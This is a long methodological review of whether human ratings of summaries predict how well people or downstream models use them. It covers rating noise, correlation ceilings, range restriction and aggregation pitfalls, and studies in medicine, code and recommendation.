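Steen and Markert had 60 Prolific workers rate summaries of 100 news articles for coherence. Individual workers agreed poorly, with an alpha of 0.22. But when the researchers split the ratings into halves with no workers or articles in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves had a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was this high partly because the systems' averages were far apart, ranging from 3.5 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale. For a given number of ratings, rating more summaries once each usually came closer to the full study's result than rating fewer summaries repeatedly, and was never further from it.

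They also found that the total number of workers matters. In simulations with equally good summarizers, when the same three people rated every summary, standard tests showed a significant difference about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%. This happens because tastes that three people happen to share can easily look like a difference in quality.

Studies of other kinds of rating disagree on whether it is better to rate more items or to collect more ratings per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which uses emotion labels, reports that spreading ratings across more items did better at all 15 budgets tested. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible than collecting fewer responses on more items. Its method accounts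 for variation in people's responses instead of averaging it away, which may explain the difference. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also finds that more raters per item are necessary when the analysis tracks each rater's behavior across items. In one dataset, the number needed rose from 40 to 100.

Paying one worker to rate each summary is probably the best use of money when choosing between summarizers by their average ratings. It works badly for choosing between two summaries of the same thread, or for catching the summary that omits the refund. A single worker would have had a 60% chance of giving summary G a 5.

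The number of summaries needed depends on how close the models are in quality. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) conclude in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* that a clear preference emerges from under 100 articles. They had freelancers rank summaries written by GPT-4 and two weaker models, FlanT5 and StableLM, for 100 articles from each of three news collections. One to three people ranked each collection. When the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of 50 from those articles, the same model in each pair of models was always preferred.

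This shows that 50 articles can give the same result as 100, but the result from 100 could still be wrong. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that a 90% chance of detecting a real preference requires about 2.63/δ² judgments, where δ is the winner's share minus one half. In one collection, the freelancers preferred GPT-4 to StableLM for 79% of articles, a preference that takes only about 31 judgments to detect. They preferred StableLM to FlanT5 for 54%, which would take more than 1,600 judgments to detect.

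The result also depended on what the freelancers were asked. GPT-4 easily beat StableLM when they ranked summaries by general preference, but StableLM clearly won when they chose the summary that best captured the main details. They narrowly preferred FlanT5 to StableLM when asked to imagine monitoring the news for important world events, although a difference that small could be chance.

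## Statistical reasons why the correlation comes out low

Suppose that more informative summaries really do lead to better replies at the espresso machine shop, and that perfect measurements of both would have a correlation of 0.60. The shop only has its workers' ratings and its supervisor's counts. When it compares the two, it may well get 0.3, 0.1 or even a negative number. (All the shop's figures in this section are invented.)

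### Noise in both measures

As in the previous section's example, three workers rate each summary, and their average rating has a reliability of 0.56. The reply scores are noisy too. The second model chooses its words partly at random, so the same summary can lead to a reply that mentions the new card in one run and omits it in another. The supervisor may also accept a vague sentence in one reply and mark it wrong in another. This example assumes that the reply scores have a reliability of 0.50.

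If the errors in the ratings are unrelated to the errors in the reply scores, they don't change how much the two rise and fall together on average. But they do spread out both sets of scores, and a correlation is the shared movement divided by the two spreads. The result is a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of results)

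For the shop, the measured correlation would be 0.60 × √(0.56 × 0.50), or about 0.32. At a correlation of 0.60, the higher-rated of two summaries leads to the better reply about 70% of the time. At 0.32, the shop sees this only about 60% of the time.

Even if informativeness fully determined reply quality, the shop would observe a correlation of only 0.53. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (2026) uses the same square root as a ceiling when comparing a model's predictions with people's ratings of images.

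The shop can reduce the noise in either the ratings or the task scores. Hiring ten workers per summary instead of three would raise the observed correlation to 0.38. If the shop kept three workers but had the second model write four replies to each summary and averaged their scores, the correlation would rise to 0.40, provided the errors in the four scores are independent. Researchers who spend their whole budget on raters may therefore do better to spend some of it on extra replies, although somebody still has to mark them.

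### Summaries that are all good

When summaries get nearly identical ratings, as in Meister and colleagues' test, other factors that affect task results can obscure any link between those results and the ratings.

Suppose the shop found its correlation of 0.60 in a mixed batch of good and bad summaries. It then drops the weak summarizers, which halves the spread of the ratings. An extra rating point still goes with as many extra correct points in the reply as before, and replies to equally rated summaries still differ as much as before. But the ratings now vary less, so they explain a smaller share of the differences between replies. If u is the new spread of ratings divided by the old one, the correlation becomes

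r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The numerator is the spread in results associated with the ratings, and the denominator is the total spread in results. With r = 0.60 and u = 0.5, the correlation is 0.30/√0.73, or about 0.35. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter along the line.

By the same formula, if the shop added some terrible summaries and doubled the spread, the correlation would rise from 0.60 to 0.83, but the ratings would be no better at separating two decent summaries. Some researchers widen the range on purpose. For example, Dai and colleagues describe a dataset that includes summaries from models trained for only 250 steps.

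In real data, automatic metrics agree much less with human ratings when the models being compared have similar metric scores. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) compared metrics with human relevance ratings of the 16 *SummEval* models. For BERTScore, which measures how similar a summary's words are in meaning to those of a reference summary, Kendall's τ was 0.77 over all pairs of models but 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest BERTScores. For ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, τ fell from 0.45 over all pairs to 0.08 over pairs within half a point of each other. Half a point was also the average improvement that recent papers reported over earlier models.

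In *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) found that agreement between metrics depended much more on how wide a range of scores the summaries covered than on whether those scores were high or low. They generated hundreds of summaries of each news article and split them into low, middle and top scorers. BERTScore and one version of ROUGE had a τ of 0.70 with each other over the full range, but only 0.32, 0.41 and 0.36 within the three groups.

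Ratings can also bunch together because the raters don't notice differences. Dai and colleagues describe a study in which five crowd workers rated dialogue summaries from 14 models. The models' average consistency scores ranged only from 3.206 to 3.400. The researchers didn't believe the models were that similar, and they published ratings from three students instead.

Noise lowers the correlation more when the range is narrow. Reliability is the share of variation that is real, so it falls when the real differences shrink and the noise stays the same. If the real spread in informativeness at the shop halves, the reliability of the ratings drops from 0.56 to 0.24 and that of the reply scores from 0.50 to 0.42. The observed correlation is then about 0.11, even though a given increase in informativeness improves the replies as much as before.

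### Too few summarizers

Comparing average scores removes most of the noise in single ratings, but it leaves very few data points. If the shop tests eight summarizers on 500 threads each, it calculates the correlation from eight pairs of averages.

A small sample makes the correlation erratic rather than consistently lower, so a low value can easily be due to chance. If the true correlation between averages is 0.60, a test of eight summarizers will produce a value below 0.30 a little under one time in five.

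The standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r is Fisher's transformation. It converts r to arctanh(r), which is approximately normally distributed with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of summarizers. For r = 0.50 and n = 8, the transformed value is 0.55 and the standard error is 0.45. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.32 to 0.89.

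| Summarizers | 95% interval around an observed r of 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.32 to 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 |

With eight summarizers, the shop can't rule out that ratings are useless, or that they are excellent.

These intervals may be too narrow, because Fisher's method assumes normally distributed data. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested the method on three datasets. They split the systems and articles in half, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. For system averages, the interval contained that correlation only 72% to 87% of the time.

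Bootstrapping worked better. It repeatedly draws a random sample from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the correlation. When the researchers resampled both systems and articles, the intervals contained the other half's correlation 82% to 98% of the time. When they resampled only articles, the intervals contained it 58% to 70% of the time, so the choice of systems causes more of the uncertainty than the choice of articles. The shop would therefore gain little by testing its eight summarizers on 5,000 threads instead of 500.

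For one version of ROUGE and the 16 *SummEval* models, the bootstrapped interval for τ ran from −0.09 to 0.84. At the lower end, ROUGE would rank more than half of the model pairs differently from the human raters.

### Averages that point the other way

In the next example, three summarizers each write three summaries of the same thread.

| Summarizer | Ratings of its summaries | Points right in the replies | Average rating | Average points |
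|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.3, 4.5, 4.7 | 4, 5, 6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Q | 3.9, 4.1, 4.3 | 5, 6, 7 | 4.1 | 6 |
| R | 3.5, 3.7, 3.9 | 6, 7, 8 | 3.7 | 7 |

Ratings and results have a correlation of 1 among each summarizer's own summaries, but −1 among the three summarizers' averages. This could happen if P is the summarizer described earlier, whose neat paragraphs raise every rating, and R writes ugly lists that include every request. The correlation across all nine summaries is −0.32, which describes neither pattern.

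*A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) shows that in machine translation, the same metric score can correspond to different human ratings depending on which system produced the translation.

Correlations are usually higher at the system level than at the summary level, because averaging cancels noise and the systems often differ widely. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) gives the example of BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. For translations into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 for systems but below 0.5 for single segments (mostly sentences). *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) notes the same pattern elsewhere. A correlation of 0.9 between system averages is therefore no evidence that a measure can pick the better of two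 summaries.

Researchers who validate summarization metrics usually report system-level correlations, according to Deutsch and colleagues. In a critique of such validation, Dai and colleagues list 15 recent benchmarks, ten of which use correlations. They don't count how many report each level, but they warn that high correlations usually reflect a metric's ability to tell apart systems that differ greatly in quality.

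"Summary level" is ambiguous. Dai and colleagues define it as the average of separate correlations, one for each source. Others calculate one correlation across all the summaries. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, distinguish four options: pooling all scores, grouping them by source, grouping them by system, and averaging each system's scores first. They applied each option with each of the three common coefficients to 32 automatic metrics. On *SummEval*, any two of the 12 combinations ranked the metrics differently, and the rankings differed more when the grouping changed. Some papers don't clearly say which grouping they used, so readers can't tell how a reported correlation of 0.4 was calculated.

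### Easy and hard sources

Pooling summaries of different sources can also create or hide a correlation, simply because some sources are harder than others. A three-week dispute over a refund, for example, is harder to summarize and to answer than a forgotten password. In both rows below, the shop has two summaries of each thread.

| How workers rate | Password thread, rating → points | Refund dispute, rating → points | Correlation over all four |
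|---|---|---|---|
| They prefer the worse summary of each thread | 4.5 → 9, 4.7 → 8 | 3.7 → 5, 3.9 → 4 | 0.88 |
| They prefer the better summary of each thread | 3.9 → 7, 4.3 → 9 | 4.3 → 5, 4.7 → 7 | 0 |

In the first row, the workers get every choice wrong, but the correlation is high because the password thread scores higher than the dispute on both measures. In the second row, they get every choice right, but they rate the dispute more generously, perhaps because it is too long to check, and this reduces the correlation to zero.

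*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared 26 machine translation metrics, including a decoy that reads only the source text. The decoy gives every translation of a segment the same score, so it can't tell a good one from a bad one. With all segments pooled, it still had a correlation of 0.262 with human scores and ranked 13th, ahead of BERTScore at 0.201. Within segments, its correlation was exactly zero.

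A correlation across a whole dataset can also reverse within groups, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) found that human ratings of accuracy and fluency correlated at 0.39 across a large collection of machine translations. Among translations of the same segment, the correlation was usually negative. Of three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book," the most accurate was the least fluent. If the same is true of summaries, fluency ratings could seem to predict correct replies across all threads, yet be higher for the less accurate of two summaries of the same thread.

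The remedy is to compare summaries of the same source. The shop can subtract each thread's average from its ratings and reply scores, then calculate a single correlation from what remains. Dilanni and Deutsch do essentially this by correlating differences between pairs of translations of the same segment. Calculating a separate correlation for each source is less stable because each one uses only a few outputs. If all the translations of a segment are perfect except one with a trivial error, that translation becomes an extreme outlier. Dilanni and Deutsch's method can also be distorted by a single wildly wrong score.

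If the shop wants ratings to flag threads that a person should handle, though, subtracting the differences between threads would remove the information it needs. In that case, it should check whether ratings identify those threads better than a measure that needs no raters, such as thread length.

### Telling noise from a real mismatch

A low correlation may mean that the measurements are noisy or that the ratings measure the wrong thing. The simplest way to tell is to estimate the reliability of both measures and compare the observed correlation with the ceiling they imply. The shop's ceiling is 0.53, and dividing its observed correlation of 0.32 by this ceiling gives the true correlation, 0.60. If the shop had observed 0.10, the corrected correlation would be only 0.19, so noise would not be the main reason it was low.

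*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) makes this correction for a model that estimates how safe streets look to people. The model's correlation with human ratings was 0.262, and noise in the ratings set a ceiling of 0.737. Correcting for that noise raises the correlation only to 0.355, so most of the gap from a perfect correlation has some other cause. The ceiling depends heavily on the number of ratings per image. With one rating, the estimated ceiling is 0.366, and a correlation of 0.262 would have been respectable. With twenty, the estimated ceiling is 0.870.

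Raters also disagree more about some summaries than others, as they did about summary G in the previous section. In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) derives a ceiling on the correlation that accounts for this uneven noise. The square of that ceiling estimates how well the ratings would correlate with those from a repeat of the whole study, so researchers can check the ceiling by collecting ratings twice.

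When a metric and human raters disagree about which summarizer is better, resampling can show how much of the disagreement comes from limited data. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, repeatedly resampled the *SummEval* data to simulate new rounds of testing. ROUGE disagreed with the experts about which of two systems was better in 29.6% of cases. Wei and Jia estimate that it would still be wrong in 29.4% of cases with unlimited articles and ratings. Almost all of the disagreement therefore came from a real mismatch between what ROUGE measures and what the experts valued.

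Correcting for noise is risky when reliability is low, because dividing by a number close to zero can give a result of almost any size. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied Spearman's correction to two measures of how hard images are for a model to learn. In 70 of 100 image categories, the corrected correlation was beyond 1 or −1, which is impossible, and the largest was about 24,000. They recommend correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then using high estimates of them to avoid overcorrecting. In simulations with 500 items, this cut the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 items and reliabilities of 0.2, 87% of runs did not qualify for correction.

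The correction assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same person rates a summary and then uses it to answer questions, a bad mood or a misread sentence could lower both scores and create a correlation that the summary didn't cause. In one of Li and Ni's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the estimate by 0.15. The correction also doesn't remove mistakes that all raters share, because it counts them as signal.

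Even a sound correction may not fit the shop's decision. The figure of 0.60 assumes perfect ratings, but the shop has to choose summaries using the average of three workers' ratings. It should correct only for the noise in the reply scores, because it cares about how good the replies to a summary usually are, not about any single draft. That gives a correlation of 0.32/√0.50, or about 0.45.

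## Evidence when a person uses the summary

*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing crowd ratings directly. In it, Mechanical Turk workers rated summaries of medical research and answered questions about them.

### Similar ratings, different comprehension

The researchers took 50 abstracts from biomedical journals. Each had a summary that a person wrote for readers without medical training, and GPT-4 wrote six more for each abstract, using a different prompt for each. In four of the prompts, the researchers asked for a single quality (informativeness, simplicity, coherence or faithfulness to the abstract). They asked for all four qualities in the fifth prompt and for no particular quality in the sixth. The 150 workers lived in the United States and had no medical training. The researchers sought five workers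 for each of the 350 summaries and got 1,346 complete responses.

A worker read one summary and could still see it while answering three multiple-choice questions about why the scientists did the study, how they did it and what they found. The worker then scored the summary from 1 to 5 for simplicity and coherence. Next, the summary disappeared and the worker wrote down what they remembered. Finally, the worker saw the summary beside the abstract and scored it for informativeness, faithfulness and background (whether it added helpful explanations).

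Workers rated GPT-4's summaries about as highly as the human ones. None of the six GPT-4 versions was rated significantly higher than the human summaries on any quality, and only the version with the informativeness prompt was rated significantly lower on one, background. Yet workers answered significantly more questions correctly when they had the human summary. The results show no significant difference in recall, although Guo and colleagues write in their discussion that readers also remembered the human summaries better.

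A developer who went by the average ratings would have concluded that GPT-4 could replace the human writers, and readers would have understood less.

GPT-4 is an old model by now, and raters sometimes do notice such differences. When Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of five 2026 models, raters scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness. They scored summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 slightly higher than the human ones for coherence.

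### How ratings can still predict comprehension

Guo and colleagues also checked whether workers who rated a summary more highly answered more questions about it correctly. They did this for all 1,346 responses and for the 459 from workers who passed an attention check and whose completion time was in the middle half. The statistical model gives each worker and each abstract a separate baseline, which reduces the influence of easy abstracts and of able readers who also rate generously.

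The table shows how much the comprehension score rose when a rating was one standard deviation higher. All ten figures are statistically significant.

| Quality | Stricter subset | All complete responses |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Background | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Coherence | 0.040 | 0.033 |
| Informativeness | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Simplicity | 0.037 | 0.034 |

Guo and colleagues call the comprehension score "normalized" without defining the word, but they averaged scores on the three questions, and their chart of the results runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, 0.048 is 4.8 percentage points, or about one more correct answer for every seven readers.

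This relationship is weak. The published counts of workers who got none, one, two or three questions right imply a standard deviation of about 0.34. Dividing the figures for all responses by 0.34 gives rough correlations of 0.08 to 0.12. With correlations that low, the higher-rated of two summaries goes with the better comprehension score about 53% of the time.

Ratings can predict comprehension within each kind of summary even though average ratings don't predict the difference between human and GPT-4 summaries. In an invented example, readers who rate a GPT-4 summary 3 get 50% of the questions right, and those who rate it 4 get 55%. For human summaries, the figures are 60% and 65%. A higher rating goes with better comprehension for both kinds. But if both get the same mix of 3s and 4s, their average ratings are equal, and readers of the human summaries still score ten percentage points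 higher. The ratings don't reflect whatever gives the human summaries their advantage. Guo and colleagues' statistical model has no term for who wrote the summary, so it wouldn't show this gap.

### The same person rated and answered

A single worker's rating and a comprehension score out of three are both noisy, so the true correlation between them could be much stronger. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.30 and the comprehension scores 0.50, Spearman's correction would raise a correlation of 0.12 to about 0.31. But the correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which may not hold here because the same person produced both scores.

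Workers also answered the questions before they rated anything, so their results may have influenced their ratings. Someone who had just struggled with three questions might well mark the summary down for simplicity. A worker might also have skimmed a summary, answered badly and given it middling scores.

Some workers clearly weren't trying. In 134 responses, the worker claimed to be an expert on the topic, although the researchers had excluded people with medical training. About half of these responses got all three questions wrong. If each question had four options, random guessing would get all three wrong 42% of the time. Still, careless work probably doesn't explain the whole link, because all five figures are slightly higher in the stricter subset.

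A better test would compare some workers' ratings of a summary with other workers' answers about it. The full data have nearly four workers per summary, which is enough to try this, but the stricter subset has only 1.3. Guo and colleagues don't report such a test, so their study doesn't show that one group's ratings predict another group's comprehension. A developer who buys ratings needs them to predict other people's comprehension, because the raters are not the eventual readers.

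One of their automatic metrics avoids the problem, because a program calculates it by trying to answer questions from the text. Its figure was 0.039 in the stricter subset, about the same as for the readers' own ratings. Differences between the texts therefore seem to affect comprehension, and a measure that doesn't involve the reader can detect some of them.

### Who decides what counts as a right answer

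The researchers used Llama-3 to write the comprehension questions, then reviewed them. They don't say whether they gave it the abstract or one of the summaries. If they gave it the human summary, the questions would suit that summary best.

Pu and colleagues wrote two sets of four questions for each of 100 news articles, one from a human summary and the other from the full article. Ten students answered each set, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer.

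| Questions written from | Correct with the human summary | Correct with the full article |
|---|---|---|
| The human summary | 54% | 32% |
| The full article | 27% | 51% |

Students with the full article did much worse than those with the summary when the questions came from the summary, even though they spent three times as long, but they did better when the questions came from the article. Similarly, if the espresso machine shop's supervisor wrote the ten points for a good reply after reading summary A, nobody would lose a point for leaving out message 31.

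Results also depend on which answers are counted as correct. In *A Methodology for Extrinsic Evaluation of Text Summarization* (2005), Dorr, Monz and colleagues asked ten people whether news stories were relevant to a given event. Each person judged 60 stories from their headlines, then from human summaries of at most 75 characters, and finally from the full text. People took under five seconds to read a headline or summary and decide, compared with about 13 seconds for the full story.

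Relevance judgments made from the summaries matched the same person's later judgment of the full story 81% of the time, but matched the official annotators' judgment only 68% of the time. For headlines, the figures were 76% and 67%. The person's own later judgment is the more sensible standard, because people browsing the news want to find stories that they themselves consider relevant.

The choice of standard also affected how well ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, seemed to predict the results. After the researchers averaged the data in groups of four, ROUGE's correlation for headlines was 0.31 when the standard was people's own judgments and −0.01 when it was the annotators' judgments. Neither correlation is statistically significant, but a poor standard could make ratings look useless in the same way.

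### One summarizer, three tasks

Pu and colleagues also had students choose topic labels for articles and score how similar two articles were. The students worked from summaries written by humans and by eight now-old programs. Each task used 100 articles or pairs of articles. The table shows some of the results. Its question-answering figures are for the questions written from full articles.

| What students read | Questions answered exactly | Topic labels correct | Error in similarity scores (lower is better) |
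|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 51% | 88% | 0.91 |
| Human summary | 27% | 91% | 0.77 |
| BRIO | 31% | 90% | 0.76 |
| GPT-3 | 20% | 90% | 0.85 |
| LexRank | 15% | 90% | 1.24 |

Among the eight programs, GPT-3 came first for topic labels, third for similarity and seventh for answering questions. Its summaries were more general, while those from the models trained on news summaries included more names, dates and numbers. Such details help readers answer questions but do little to help them choose a label. They may even make that choice harder, because students who read the full article tended to choose more labels.

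All eight programs scored between 87.7% and 90.4% on labeling, so ranking first is only weak evidence that a program is better at it. More importantly, a program's question-answering results barely predicted its labeling results, with correlations between −0.2 and 0.2 across the eight programs.

If two tasks are unrelated, no single rating can predict both well. The highest correlation it could have with both at once is about 0.7, by the arithmetic used earlier for workers and experts. But eight programs are too few to establish that the tasks are unrelated.

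Pu and colleagues compared the task results with 14 automatic metrics, not with crowd ratings. The metrics' correlations with question answering results were mostly above 0.8. Correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.75 for topic labeling and were lower still for similarity. Crowd ratings might predict the results better or worse than these metrics, but a summary's rating, like its metric scores, stays the same whatever the task.

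### When the reader also has the source

The workers in Guo's study had to answer questions using only the summary. Programmers and doctors can usually check the source too, so the quality of the summary affects their work less.

In *A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization* (2020), Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues showed 45 programmers, mostly undergraduates, short pieces of Java code, each with a one-line summary written by either a person or a neural network. The programmers answered three questions about each of ten pieces, such as what would happen if a certain value changed, and rated the summaries from 1 to 5. Four graders then scored the answers from 1 to 5.

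The result resembles Guo's. Answers averaged 3.52 with human summaries and 3.40 with machine summaries, a small but statistically significant difference, while the ratings did not differ significantly. The human summaries weren't always good. One was "begin UML doc" for code that copies an entry, and the machine summary described that code correctly.

Unlike in Guo's study, the ratings didn't predict whether individual answers were correct (Spearman's ρ = −0.022). The published p-value implies roughly 860 pairs of scores, so the true correlation is unlikely to be much above 0.05. However, the programmers could see the code, so their skill and the code's difficulty probably determined most of their scores on the task. In that case, even perfect ratings of the summaries could have predicted only a little. Word-overlap metrics did slightly better than the ratings, with correlations of about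 0.15 among the machine summaries.

A summary can still influence people who have the source. In another exercise, programmers had to write a missing part of a program that stored a network of connections in a table. Among those with human summaries, 75% used the table, compared with 20% of those with machine summaries. The machine summaries never mentioned the table, but programmers could see it in the code. Stapleton and colleagues present this as an observation rather than a statistical result.

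Doctors in a more recent trial liked their summaries much more than they measurably benefited from them. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025), Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues asked eight doctors to answer 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. The doctors had the medical record for every patient and, for half of the patients, also had a summary that a language model had written from earlier notes.

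| | Record only | Record and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 10.3 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Answers correct | 88.1% | 86.7% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Yet seven of the eight physicians said the summaries would save them time, and all eight said they were likely or very likely to use them. They rated 93% of the summaries somewhat or very useful.

They may still be right that the summaries saved time. The trial was small, and a rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% interval from about one minute slower to almost three minutes faster with a summary. Physicians were also new to the summaries, and practice made more difference than the summary did. They took 12.5 minutes for their first patient and 8.6 for their last.

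Physicians who relied on the summary for more questions finished faster (ρ = −0.62). This doesn't show that the summary made them faster, because they chose when to use it. They may have turned to the record when a question was hard or the summary looked incomplete, and those cases would have taken longer anyway.

### A trial in which ratings and comprehension agreed

Ratings and results agreed in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (2026), by Bert, Rosset and colleagues. The researchers wrote a realistic Italian discharge letter, which summarizes a hospital stay for the patient, and had GPT-4 rewrite it in simpler language. In one study, 341 adults each read one of the two letters. In another, 791 medical and nursing students each read one of two longer versions. Participants with odd ages got one letter, and those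 with even ages got the other.

The adults had a median comprehension score of 4 out of 5 with GPT-4's letter and 2 with the original. They also rated GPT-4's letter higher, with a median of 4 versus 1 for ease of reading and 4 versus 2 for overall satisfaction. The students also understood more of GPT-4's letter and rated it more highly.

This is encouraging but weak evidence about ratings in general, because each study compared only two letters. With two texts, ratings and comprehension would agree half the time by chance. The gap in quality was also unusually large, so it was easier for raters to notice than the gap in Guo's study.

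The benefit also depended on the reader's background. After adjustment for other differences, GPT-4's letter raised comprehension by 1.7 points among adults without a healthcare background and by 0.5 among those with one. Results from a crowd of nurses could therefore have greatly understated the letter's benefit to patients.

Even in these studies, higher ratings did not always come with better performance. Adults gave GPT-4's letter a median rating of 4 for whether they could follow its instructions without further explanation, compared with 2 for the original letter. But they were not significantly better in either study at using GPT-4's letter to find the date of the follow-up appointment, which patients need to know.

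Many medical comparisons rely on ratings alone. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients rated AI summaries of scan reports as easier to understand than the originals, by 1.2 points for simple cases and 1.6 for complex ones. Differences that large make it plausible that patients understood more, as in Bert's trial, but smaller differences would be weaker evidence.

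Adding ratings together can hide differences that matter later. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital without knowing who had written which. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the AI and the physicians' summaries. But the AI summaries were less complete and more concise, and these differences canceled out in the total. A physician's summary was trusted by both of its reviewers 95.5% of the time, compared with 85.3% for an AI summary. A doctor who takes over the patient's care may need one of the missing details and have no use for the extra conciseness.

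### Readers with a question of their own

Crowd workers usually rate summaries of texts they had no reason to read. In *Information Satisfaction* (2026), Cachola, Kriz and colleagues instead recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, who asked questions that came up in their own work. The team avoided crowdsourcing because crowd workers would have had to make up questions.

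For each question, a search engine found ten paper abstracts. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, each summarized them twice, once tailoring the summary to the reader's field, expertise and purpose. The reader then compared the four summaries in a knockout tournament, without knowing which was which. The volunteer readers completed 140 tournaments.

Readers preferred the personalized summary in 58.5% of 248 comparisons with a generic one. When DeepSeek wrote both, the personalized one had an estimated 65% chance of winning (95% interval: 50% to 77%). The choice of model mattered more, with DeepSeek winning 73% of its first-round comparisons with Llama.

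None of the automatic metrics tested, including language models that judged the summaries using the reader's profile, agreed with these choices much better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.18 to 0.17.

These are still preferences, and nobody measured whether the winning summaries helped readers do their work. Readers rejected both summaries in about one in twelve first-round pairs because neither met their needs.

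The study also casts doubt on the standard practice of checking ratings by measuring agreement between readers. Cachola and colleagues didn't measure it because they expected readers with different backgrounds to disagree about the same summary. If a researcher gives a detailed summary 5 and a practical one 2, and a nurse does the reverse, both summaries average 3.5. Their low agreement would look like noise, even though each reader could have said reliably which summary was more useful to them.

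## Evidence when another model uses the summary

The espresso machine shop passes its summaries to a second model. A direct test of whether ratings predict how well this works needs people's ratings of the summaries and scores for the second model's output. Very few studies collect both. Two did so for individual summaries, but neither hired crowd workers. Another compared people's ratings with a model's results for four kinds of text. The rest of the evidence is indirect because the researchers used a program's ratings, a simpler task or no ratings.

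### Predicting what someone will watch or buy next

In *UserSumBench*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested summaries of people's past activity, which a recommendation system can use instead of a long list of purchases. Gemini Advanced summarized 600 histories, 200 each from a film site (MovieLens), a business review site (Yelp) and Amazon's product reviews. Six raters divided up the summaries and labeled each one Good or Bad. A summary had to answer the request (for example, by describing someone's taste in films instead of just listing what they had watched), match the facts in the history, and mention at least one of the person's top three categories, such as a film genre.

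Gemini 1.5 Pro then used each summary to answer four multiple-choice questions about what the person did next. Two questions were about the item and two were about its category. For one question of each kind, the model also saw the person's 20 latest activities. A summary passed if the model answered at least three questions correctly.

| Histories | Raters and prediction test agreed | Pearson's r |
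|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 71% | 0.36 |
| Yelp | 74% | 0.46 |
| Amazon | 73% | 0.37 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as strong alignment, but two coin tosses would agree half the time. If the raters and the test had each approved half of the summaries, a correlation of 0.4 would mean that 70% of the summaries rated Good passed, compared with 30% of those rated Bad. That would help a developer decide which summaries a person should check, though many bad ones would still go unchecked. The correlations are also fairly uncertain. Fisher's method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.48 for the correlation of 0.36.

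Noise probably lowered these figures. Each summary had a single rater and a single pass-or-fail result, and in two of the four questions the model could partly rely on the recent activities instead of the summary. But the raters' checks suited the test unusually well, because the raters looked for the person's main categories and half of the questions were about categories. A general rating for informativeness might well have predicted the results less accurately.

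The study can't show whether raters could choose the better of two summaries, because each history had only one summary. Some of the correlation may exist because some people's habits are easy both to summarize and to predict.

### Listeners who rate their own profiles

In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) asked 64 people who worked for Deezer, a music streaming service, to rate summaries of their own musical taste. Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote four profiles of every participant, based on 15 tracks they had played often in the past 30, 90, 180 or 365 days. Participants rated how well each profile matched their taste, from 1 to 7, without knowing that five of the 17 profiles they saw described other people. To allow for generous raters, the researchers subtracted each participant's median rating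 of these decoys from their ratings.

A recommender then converted each profile and the track descriptions into lists of numbers and ranked the tracks by how similar they were to the profile. For each participant, it had to find ten tracks the person had played among 1,000 they hadn't.

Higher ratings were associated with slightly better recommendations for Llama's and Gemini's profiles, but not for DeepSeek's. Sguerra and colleagues describe ratings and recommendation performance as "only weakly correlated", though they report a slope for each model rather than an overall coefficient.

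The length of the listening period made no significant difference to average ratings, but longer periods improved the recommendations from DeepSeek's and Gemini's profiles, partly because the test tracks came from the whole year. Ratings depended more on which model wrote the profile, and Llama's profiles consistently rated highest. Sguerra and colleagues suspect that style was the reason. Llama often named artists and songs despite instructions not to focus on them, and some participants liked this.

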